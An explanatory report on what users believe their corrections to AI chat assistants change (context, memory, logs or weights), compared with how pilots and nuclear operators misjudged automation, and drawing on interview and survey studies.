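# What people think their feedback to AI changes, and what it does change

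## What can feedback to an AI system change?

Feedback to an AI system is anything a person tells it about its own behaviour. People often give feedback to chat assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude by correcting a wrong date, pressing the thumbs-down button, approving a plan or setting a standing rule. The companies that build these assistants also pay people to compare answers and mark the better one. Some feedback affects only the rest of one conversation, some carries over to the user's later conversations, and a small part eventually changes the assistant for everybody. Users can rarely tell which has happened, because the assistant tends to acknowledge every correction in the same polite way.

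Suppose a woman is using an AI assistant to write a leaflet on back pain. The draft cites a website she knows is a front for a supplement seller, so she types, "Never use that source again." The assistant apologises and agrees. If she had told a human research assistant the same thing, she could reasonably expect him to remember it the next day, be wary of similar websites, and perhaps warn a colleague. With an AI assistant, her instruction could end up in four places.

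Her feedback certainly enters the context, the text a model works from when it produces a reply. The programmer Willison (2024) explains in *Training is not the same as chatting* that the input for each reply is the whole conversation so far plus the newest message. So her ban is included again with every message she sends, and later replies will tend to respect it. It drops out if the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

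Her feedback may also be saved in stored memory, meaning notes or past chats that a product keeps outside the model and inserts into later contexts. If the product saves a note of the ban, the note can appear in a conversation she starts next month. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction that memory should carry forward, which is like her instruction but about a person instead of a website. But OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation, so she can't be sure the ban will be saved.

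The provider also keeps a chat log, a record of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them and then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already separated from the account. The log changes the replies people get only if the product's memory feature draws on it or a developer later trains a model on it.

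The last thing feedback could change is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A change to the weights would affect everyone who uses the model, but it is also the change a user is least able to bring about by typing.

| Where the sentence lands | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Context | While the conversation continues and its text still fits | That conversation |
| Stored memory | Until the user or the product revises or deletes the note | The same user's later conversations |
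| Chat log | Usually until the user deletes the chat, plus a retention period | No one's assistant, unless the product or a developer draws on it |
| Weights | Until the developer changes or replaces the model | Everyone who uses that model |

Undoing a change in one place may not undo it in the others. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and the memory page's "Don't mention this again" button reduces mentions of a topic without deleting the original material. Changes to the weights are even harder to undo. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer versions of Claude, says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but that the user's data stays in models the company has already trained.

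### How a model replies with fixed weights

A language model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict what text is likely to come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a page for the general public, illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's first guesses at the next word are close to random. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, across millions of sentences, until the guesses become good. A second stage, which uses example answers and human judgements of answers, makes the model behave like an assistant instead of just continuing the text it is given.

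For most products, training then stops and the developer puts the model into service. To produce a reply, the model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. None of this changes the weights. Willison quotes an Anthropic engineer, Jason Clinton, who described the Claude 3 model of the time as a single unchanging file, loaded onto tens of thousands of identical servers. In a system like that, the file is the same before and after it produces the apology about the supplement website, and a stranger in another country is using an identical copy.

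The software picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. This makes it hard to tell whether a correction worked. If the woman asks her question again and the website is missing from the answer, her ban may be the reason, or the website may have been left out by chance.

Willison wrote his piece partly because he had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, hoping to train a better bot. He called this wasted effort, which is still true as far as the model's weights are concerned, but his broader advice that each new conversation starts from a clean slate is now out of date. ChatGPT's memory feature was a month old when he wrote, and he described it as a prompting trick that adds short notes to later conversations. By 2026, a background process was compiling such notes from a user's past chats without the user asking. Transformer's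 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, which he can consult later but is not changed by writing.

Developers can keep updating a model's weights after release, and at least one company does. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model on what its users do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns people's responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the updated model and releases it if it has not got worse. A programmer who sends Composer an annoyed message may therefore help change its weights the same day. The signal is so noisy that the method needs very large batches, so her response is combined with those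 of other users, and everyone gets the same updated model. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights, given its own graded answers, diagnosed a failure and edited the weights behind it. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. The feedback was marks on test questions, which are very different from a user's passing remark. Developers still usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, and people then use the frozen version for months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this process using an imaginary coding assistant.

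### Remembering everything, remembering nothing

Psychologists would call the woman's idea of what her sentence did a mental model, meaning a person's working idea of how a system operates, which they use to predict what it will do. An anthropomorphic mental model treats a machine as a person who understands, remembers, intends and learns. People easily form this kind of model when a machine converses with them. When a human colleague takes in a correction, hearing it, remembering it and changing how they act are more or less one event. In a chat product, these steps involve separate components, and any of them can happen without the others.

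In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University, distinguishes three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what training has left in the weights, a lossy compression of the training data. Contextual memory is the text in the current input. External memory is everything the product keeps outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and documents. The first two correspond to the weights and the context. External memory includes both stored memory and the chat log, but it is useful to separate them when discussing feedback, because a saved note is meant to shape later replies to the user, while a log may never affect any.

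Lin's six misconceptions concern next-word prediction, the idea that models only produce an average of the internet, the copying of training data, memory, the nature of fine-tuning, and understanding. People make two opposite errors about memory. Some think of the assistant as an ever-growing diary that learns from each conversation and keeps the user's secrets. Others think it remembers nothing and that any continuity is a trick of the interface. Both views are partly right, since the weights stay fixed in ordinary use but products do keep notes. The first view leads people to trust apparent learning too much, and the second leads designers to build systems as if no information carried over. Lin would have people ask where the information is stored, how long it stays there and what the product does with it, instead of "does the model remember me?"

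Lin's paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how many people hold either view, but interviews have found views close to both. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that some users thought memory lasted only within a single chat window, while others thought it was an extension of the training data. Some of the first group opened new chats to "reset" an assistant that was stuck on a bad instruction. A new chat clears the context, but it may not remove an instruction that has also been saved to memory.

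Lin argues that even experts such as researchers and policymakers have "folk theories", which are informal ways of explaining something. One of Lin's examples is an American Psychological Association policy, which warns authors that the organisation running an AI tool will likely have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this lumps together places with different rules on access, retention and training. The objection is fair but a bit harsh on the policy, because providers do log ordinary chats by default.

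People could correct a mistaken mental model if the machine showed them what had changed. Status information is what a machine displays about its own state, such as a fuel gauge reading, a warning light, or a notice that the product has saved a memory. Researchers who study how people operate machines often call this "feedback" too, which is confusing because it goes from the machine to the person, while a correction goes from the person to the machine. The assistant's reply "Understood, I won't use it again" is easy to mistake for status information, but it is generated text like any other reply and can appear whether or not the product has saved a note.

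### The thermostat and the gas pedal

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the classic study of a wrong mental model in ordinary life, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories of how they work. In the first, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Kempton calls this the "feedback theory", in the engineer's sense of a self-regulating loop, but this report calls it the "switch theory" to avoid confusion with feedback to AI. Heating engineers regard it as simplified but essentially right. In the second, the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes heat flow faster. People who hold this theory turn the dial well past the temperature they want in order to warm a cold house quickly. But the furnace runs at a constant rate, so the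 house doesn't reach that temperature any sooner.

Kempton's clearest example of a valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties who compared the thermostat dial to a gas pedal. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats but gave a complete theory of them, with predictions and operating rules. He didn't always act on it, because cranking up the heat felt sinful to his "Calvinist or Puritan" side. Sometimes he set the dial to a comfortable temperature and waited, as a switch theorist would.

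Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory, but acknowledged that he had little evidence for this. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two described the whole theory and at least three more described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted to heat a house quickly, depending on what researchers had asked them first.

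A later field trial is consistent with this but doesn't settle the number. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon, James and Gauthier, 2022) tracked the settings of smart radiator valves in 47 care-home flats for a year. Residents adjusted the valves in line with how the controls work in 49% of the flats, adjusted them often and by some strategy of their own in 26.5%, and hardly touched them in the rest. However, dial settings are weak evidence of beliefs, since frequent changes might, as Kempton remarked, come from a couple fighting over the temperature.

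Kempton argues that the valve theory often works. People who follow it turn the heat up in colder weather, which a perfect thermostat would make unnecessary, but in many real houses draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. Someone who comes in from the frost to a cold house will also feel comfortable sooner with the dial set high for a while, because walls and furniture warm more slowly than the air. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. The switch theory describes the thermostat more accurately, but one woman told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from it, wrongly insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing.

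So people who hold the valve theory seldom see evidence against it, and when they do, they can adjust the theory to fit. Bill had noticed his parents' furnace turning itself on and off at night and decided that it must be a more sophisticated kind. When Kempton questioned him, he worked out a partial switch theory, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Three other people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the dial.

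A wrong mental model can survive because it usually works, and treating a chat assistant as a person usually works. When the woman bans the website, the assistant probably avoids it for the rest of the conversation, and may still avoid it next week if the product has saved a note. The failures come later or elsewhere, in a new chat without the note or on a colleague's account, and by then "it forgot" is as convenient an explanation as Bill's. An anthropomorphic model isn't necessarily a bad one, though. The engineers preferred the switch theory, and the metaphor Kempton heard behind it was a little person who feels the cold and works a switch.

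Bill's thermostat kept working the same way from year to year, but chat users have the added difficulty of understanding a system that changes. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with notes that mostly needed an explicit cue, gained access to past chats a year later, and changed again in June 2026. A user's correct idea of how it works could therefore be wrong a year later.

For any piece of feedback, we need to find out which change the person expects and which change occurs. This matters to the woman with her leaflet, but more to an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking or shaping an AI system's behaviour, such as a reviewer, rater, developer or supervisor of AI agents. A supervisor who tells one coding agent to leave the payment files alone has added a sentence to one context. If she believes she has set a rule for every agent in the company, she may stop checking the others,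 even though nothing about them has changed.

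## How did pilots and reactor operators misjudge what their actions had changed?

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators supervise machines that carry out instructions largely on their own. Researchers have tested what pilots think their instructions do, and accident investigators have compared what operators did with what the machine was doing at the time, sometimes second by second. The pilots and operators had studied their machines and were licensed to operate them, so their mistakes help test whether only untrained people misjudge what they have told a machine to do.

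### Twenty pilots and an autothrottle

Pilots of the Boeing 737-300, an airliner from the 1980s, can steer by hand, dial a target such as an altitude or heading into a panel, or program a whole route into a computer for the automation to follow. The automation has many modes, which are settings that determine how it interprets and acts on an input. Pilots command some mode changes, and others happen automatically, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

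In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested how well pilots keep track of all this. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had almost finished training to switch to it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes. Sarter and Woods built the flight around situations that had confused pilots in their earlier research, and also asked the pilots about events there wasn't time to simulate.

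Just before takeoff, each pilot was asked how to abort it at 40 knots. The answer depends on the autothrottle, a system that sets engine thrust automatically. In a normal takeoff, the pilot pushes the throttle levers forward and presses a button on them, and the autothrottle then moves the levers to takeoff thrust. It keeps driving them towards that setting until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. It then switches to a mode called throttle hold, in which it stops moving the levers and the pilot can put them anywhere.

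A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots gets the expected result only for a moment. The pull moves the levers but doesn't change the autothrottle's target, so the autothrottle, which is still in takeoff mode, pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. If the pilot made the same pull at 70 knots, the levers would stay back.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect it, three realised they had left it out, and two weren't sure and suggested holding the levers back by hand just in case. The remaining four pilots had said straight away that they would disconnect it, but one of them thought this was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if it stayed connected. Sarter and Woods counted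 13 pilots who didn't understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff. Another three understood it but didn't use what they knew, which the researchers call inert knowledge.

The pilots gave these answers aloud, and a pilot in a real cockpit might feel the levers creeping forward and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't know the levers will move has no reason to be ready for it. The researchers also chose situations likely to expose gaps in knowledge, so we can't use the 16 out of 20 figure to estimate how often pilots get aborted takeoffs wrong in service.

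The approach mode, which steers the aircraft down radio beams to the runway, caused similar trouble. The researchers asked pilots how they would get out of it if air traffic control ordered a change of heading and altitude to avoid another aircraft. Six pilots thought pressing the approach key again would switch the mode off, as it would on many household devices, and five thought choosing another vertical mode would. Neither method works on this aircraft, but three others do: pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, retuning a radio, or turning off the autopilot together with both flight directors, the display guides that show pilots where to steer. Only three pilots could name all three methods, and seven couldn't name any. Sarter and Woods put the number of pilots who suggested a method that would fail at seven in their results but 14 in their discussion, so the exact share is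 uncertain.

Some mistakes showed up in what pilots did as well as in what they said. Eight of the 20 switched on the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't start to descend. Seven entered new flight path targets but at least once failed to activate a mode that would make the aircraft fly towards them.

Experience seems to have reduced some of these mistakes but not others. Five of the six pilots in training failed to activate a mode, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. On the aborted takeoff, Sarter and Woods found no major difference between the groups. This makes sense if pilots learn mainly from what the aircraft does. Someone who forgets to activate a mode can find out on an ordinary flight, when the aircraft fails to turn or descend. Aborted takeoffs are rare, so a pilot can have the wrong idea of how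 to do one for years without suspecting it. One pilot commented "I never knew that I did not know this" after the simulated flight.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots use the same display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on the display, and the pilot has to check a separate indication to see which one the aircraft will follow.

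With simple machines, a mode error can happen only after a person does something. More advanced automation can also make an indirect mode change, entering a mode the pilot hasn't selected. For example, if a 737 pilot sets too steep a climb, the automation may switch modes to keep the airspeed safe. None of the six pilots in training could say that this would happen, and five of the 14 experienced pilots couldn't either.

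Sarter and Woods think that an indirect mode change, which the crew hadn't asked for, contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore, India, in 1990. A pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected earlier, so the automation had already started to level off. Selecting a lower altitude during that phase also activates a mode called open descent, which sets the engines to idle and controls speed by changing the pitch of the nose. The aircraft sank much too fast, and the crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know how close he was to the earlier altitude.

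Researchers call events like this automation surprises, because the automation does something its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that such surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

- The automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- Its users have gaps in their mental models of how it works in different situations.
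- It provides weak status information about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually noticed a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew past the point where it should have started to descend, and seldom from the displays. They base this general judgement on simulator sessions, incident reports and conversations with pilots, and give no figure for it. A result from the 1993 experiment is consistent with it. When the radio beam that guides the aircraft's descent failed, some pilots took several minutes to realise that its indications had vanished from a display they were looking straight at. Most surprises do no serious harm, but a crew that doesn't notice one until the aircraft does something unexpected has less time to correct the problem.

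Some designers told Woods and Sarter that in such incidents the system had "performed as designed" and the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter object to this explanation, and equally to blaming automation itself. They see these incidents as failures of coordination between people and machines, to which displays, training and procedures all contribute.

### An indicator light at Three Mile Island

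A light that worked as designed misled the operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen enough for the valve to close. The control system signaled it to close, but it stuck open.

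According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone shut a backup valve behind it. By then the reactor had lost much of its cooling water.

The mistake about the valve led the operators to misjudge their own actions. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and their training had taught them not to let the system fill up. So they cut the emergency cooling pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and later drained off water as well. They thought they were preventing the system from overfilling, but steam was soon forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, which kept the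 reading high while the core was losing the water that covered it. The Commission concluded that if the operators had not cut back the pumps, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

Other instrument readings suggested that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below it as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, assumed that it was still cooling down after the valve had opened briefly. Bill, the man in Kempton's thermostat study, similarly explained away his parents' furnace. Zewe's mistake was more excusable because more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

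The Commission put only part of the blame on the operators. Their training was deficient, and the industry had already had a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor's manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

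### The stall warning on Air France 447

At Three Mile Island, a control room light looked the same whether or not the relief valve had closed. On Air France flight 447, the stall warning could stop as the stall got worse and start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, after salvage crews recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

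Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of rules with fewer protections. In normal law, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back, but in alternate law it can. The blocked probes had therefore changed what a pull on the stick could do, just as reaching 64 knots changes what a pull on a 737's throttles can do. The BEA thought the pilot flying may not have fully realised this and may have believed the aircraft couldn't stall.

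The pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When it stopped, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The silence came from a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. When all three of the aircraft's airspeed measurements are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning can't sound. The stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below this limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again, and the warning came back because the aircraft was still stalled. When he raised the nose, the measured speed dropped and the warning stopped. A pilot going by the sound alone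 would have learned to raise the nose when he needed to lower it.

At least twice, the pilot pulled the nose up when the warning returned, but this doesn't prove that he was reacting to the sound. The BEA thought he may have taken the noise and shaking of the stall as signs of flying too fast, and earlier in the emergency his flight director had been showing a command to raise the nose. Some brief warnings right after the autopilot disconnected may also have made the crew doubt the alarm. The rule didn't cause the stall, and the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned to the cockpit from a rest break. The warning stopped at about that time and then kept starting and stopping, which made it harder for him to work out what was wrong.

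### Folk models among the experts

Sarter and Woods attribute most of the errors in their experiment to gaps in the pilots' mental models and to a lack of "mode awareness", the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Lack of mode awareness may not explain much, because the term mostly redescribes the problem that a pilot can't say what the autothrottle will do.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make this kind of complaint about the study of people and machines in general. Their main example of a folk model is complacency, which researchers often use to explain why people fail to check automation. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could show them to be false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They want researchers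 to focus more on what people do and less on uncertain inferences about states of mind.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three other concepts that critics had called folk models: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance. An operator could know exactly what was going on and still respond badly, so "he lost situation awareness" doesn't just mean "he made a mistake".

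This reply works well for concepts that researchers know how to measure separately from mistakes. It is weaker for mode awareness if the only evidence that pilots lacked it is the errors it is supposed to explain. The aborted-takeoff result doesn't depend on the concept, because it comes from asking pilots a specific question about what to do at 40 knots. Anyone who doubts the result can ask another 20 pilots the same question.

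The term "anthropomorphic mental model" needs the same care. Suppose we say that the woman with the leaflet expects the assistant to remember her ban because she thinks of it as a person. If that expectation is our only evidence that she thinks of it this way, the explanation is circular. We would need separate evidence, such as the reasons she gives or other predictions she makes that would only make sense about a person.

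Researchers still disagree about how to explain automation surprises. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes them as a continuing safety concern and contrasts two approaches. One compares an individual's thinking with what that person should have known and done. The other looks at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. At Three Mile Island, the first approach might lead an investigator to ask why Zewe discounted the hot pipe, and the second to ask why the control room's designers had connected the light to the command instead of the valve.

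### How far the comparison with chat assistants goes

A chat product can have modes too. It may save a note of the woman's ban on the website, but only if the memory feature is on. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions can also apply. ChatGPT's memory system compiles notes in the background without being asked, users have conflicting ideas of how memory works, and the assistant's replies are a poor guide to the system's state.

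The reply "Understood" is in one respect worse than the light at Three Mile Island, because the light at least depended on a real signal. A genuine notice that the product has saved a memory is more like the light. It confirms that a note exists, but not that later replies will follow it, which is what the user wants to know.

The autothrottle, however, follows fixed logic, which makes it more predictable than a chat assistant. It does the same thing below 64 knots on every takeoff, so a pilot has to learn the rule only once, and an examiner can mark an answer right or wrong. A chat assistant's wording depends partly on chance, and its developer may change the product next month, so often the most a well-informed user can say is that a correction makes the mistake less likely for now. We should therefore expect wrong beliefs about chat assistants to be harder to correct, and harder for researchers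 to score, than wrong beliefs about throttles.

The difference in training is harder to interpret. Licensed pilots misjudged their own inputs, but ordinary users don't necessarily do much worse, because the pilots were dealing with many interacting modes and Sarter and Woods had picked out the hard cases. A chat user has fewer settings to understand and can usually stop, reread the conversation and try again. But nobody puts chat users in a simulator to show them where their ideas fail. The pilots' results give us a reason to test users' beliefs, but not an estimate of how many users are wrong.

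Most of the pilots' and operators' errors also had nothing to do with treating a machine as a person. Expecting a lever to stay where you put it, or a second press of a button to cancel the first, is a belief about how levers and buttons work. Sarter and Woods do liken one error to communicating with another human being. Pilots entered a new target without activating a mode to reach it, whereas a human crew member who heard the new altitude would understand that he was supposed to fly to it. But Sarter and Woods also mention a simpler explanation, which is that the pilots mostly forgot the two modes whose buttons are on a different panel from the keyboard where they had typed the target. And in the joke Woods and Sarter quote about software so obscure that users must treat it as a "quirky, but powerful, person", users treat the software as a person because they already find it obscure.

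Making assistants seem less human might help with some mistakes, but people also misjudge machines that have no human manner when the machine's state is hidden and its signals are easy to misread. If an assistant responded to corrections with just a green light, its users could still be wrong about what they had changed.

Pilots have one advantage over chat users because they can usually tell before the flight is over that the aircraft isn't doing what they intended. If a correction to an assistant fails to carry over, the first sign may appear weeks later or in another user's chat.

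## What do people believe happens when they correct a chat assistant?

After the woman with the leaflet bans the supplement seller's website, she might think the assistant has learned something from her, that it will remember the ban next week, or that it will now keep the website out of other people's leaflets too. She might think deleting the chat would undo all this. Or she might suspect that nothing she types makes any difference. A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others, for example by thinking that the assistant learns from all its users but doesn't remember them individually.

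Researchers have mostly studied these beliefs indirectly, through interviews and surveys about privacy or memory, and few have asked people what a correction accomplishes. In a typical study, *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people start booking a hotel through ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and then draw where their data went. This is a reasonable way to study privacy, but people who worry about privacy hope the system won't keep what they typed, while people who correct a mistake usually hope it will, so we can't assume they would describe the system the same way in both situations.

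### Learning from the user

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) comes closest to addressing this question directly, though the study is small and several years old. Researchers interviewed 19 people, 18 of whom used ChatGPT and one Bing's chatbot, and asked each to draw how the system uses what people type, both to produce answers and to improve. Eighteen of the 19 gave a clear answer about improvement, and all 18 thought that users' input plays some part in it.

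Eight of them thought the system used their input to judge whether people were satisfied, and over time gave more answers like the ones people had rated highly. One thought human reviewers might label old answers as good or bad and decide which to reuse. The other ten saw their input as training data that could influence later answers or even reappear in them. Both ideas are partly true. The first resembles training on human judgements, and the second fits ChatGPT's default setting at the time, which allowed OpenAI to train on chats.

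Two of the ten thought they were training a model of their own. One had noticed ChatGPT's answers getting much better during a conversation, and concluded that the model was personalised to her. The answers may really have improved, because each message she sent added to the context, but this would have happened without any change to the model. The other woman didn't want to share her account because she thought someone else's messages would interfere with the training. She was wrong about the training, but ChatGPT gained a memory feature the following year, so one person's chats on a shared account can now affect the replies another person gets.

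Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how people without technical training arrive at theories like these. People interpreted terms such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and made analogies with familiar objects. The woman who saw her answers improve was reasoning from her own use. Someone who comes across the term "machine learning" while chatting might wrongly suppose that the machine is learning right then. Li and colleagues also found that people's theories shape how they use chatbots. A wrong theory can therefore waste effort, as it did for the people Willison heard from, who spent weeks trying to train ChatGPT.

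### Remembering the correction

The 18 interviews in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* produced four mental models of memory. In one, memory lasts only as long as the chat window. In another, it is an extension of the training data. One participant who leaned towards the second view worried that the company might relabel his old chats and put them into the model. Someone who had just corrected a mistake would be glad to believe the same thing.

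In the third model, the assistant selects what to keep. A software engineering student suggested that it analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs to remember and places them in a separate "memory". This describes a product that saves notes fairly well. The fourth group didn't know what happens. One person wasn't sure a memory function existed, and a 19-year-old who worked on AI research said he had never used it. The participants were Chinese, mostly students or recent graduates in their twenties, and many had technical backgrounds. If they were unsure, the general public probably has no clearer idea, but 18 interviews are too few to estimate how common each model is.

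Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users and found more confident beliefs. The users said that, unlike human memory, ChatGPT's memory doesn't forget and is detailed, accurate and unemotional. The first three claims are too generous, since OpenAI warns that the memory is incomplete.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people go wrong because they treat the assistant as a person. We expect a human colleague to forget things, so someone who expects perfect recall is thinking of something more like a tape recorder. But the users also saw ChatGPT's memory as good for building a relationship, as human memory is, so they seem to have mixed the two views. Either view could lead the woman to assume that the assistant had stored her ban safely.

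Most of Chen and colleagues' participants overestimated how reliable ChatGPT's memory was, yet were also unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered about them. This may be because they were thinking of the things they wanted ChatGPT to remember, whereas it had also kept things they had mentioned in passing.

What people hear about AI also affects these beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found in experiments that people who had watched a video presenting language models as companions believed more strongly than other groups that the models could, for example, remember things or have intentions. A follow-up with 604 people found the same. But "remember things" is ambiguous. Someone could agree that a model remembers because it knows the capital of France, because it can refer to an earlier message,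 or because it brought up their dog a month later. Only the last would make them expect a correction to carry over to later conversations.

### Improving the assistant for everyone

Autonomous Intelligence's public essay *How One Conversation Changed ChatGPT for Everyone* expresses the belief that each correction is a small update to the system. After the writer challenged ChatGPT on a medical topic, its answers became more cautious, moving from "This is proven" to "Studies to date show". The writer concludes that the next person to ask a similar question will get the more careful wording.

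The wording changed, as we would expect once the writer's objections were in the context. The essay offers no evidence that anyone else's answers changed. To check, the writer would have had to ask the same question from an unconnected account several times before the conversation and several times after it, since answers also vary by chance. The essay shows that at least one person holds the belief, but not how many do.

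Several people in the 2023 interviews thought something similar but were less certain about what one conversation can do. Of the ten who saw their input as training data, eight thought it could go into a model that everyone uses. One of them imagined ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and thought users' conversations would be added to the material it searches. Another liked to test ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things" and wanted to be able to keep those chats out of the training data because they "would just make the AI go insane". He was right that the company could train on his chats, but he probably overestimated how much damage one person's nonsense could do among everyone else's messages.

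*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users about the product's feedback features. OpenAI had originally asked people to report risks and harms, but the respondents who sent written comments mostly wrote about performance and seem to have thought the feedback was meant to improve it. It's unclear from the survey whether they expected ChatGPT to improve by the next message or the next model, or whether they thought a correction typed into the chat would have the same effect as the feedback form.

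We know more about what people do when they're certain that an AI is learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything, so someone who only wants money should accept even a low offer. The proposals came from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

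WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people playing for $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. An earlier paper by the same researchers sums up the behaviour in its title, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*.

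These experiments show that people care enough about what an AI learns from them to give up a few dollars. But the researchers told participants whether their choices trained an AI, while chat users have to guess. The experiments therefore show what people may do if they believe they are teaching an AI, but not how many chat users believe it.

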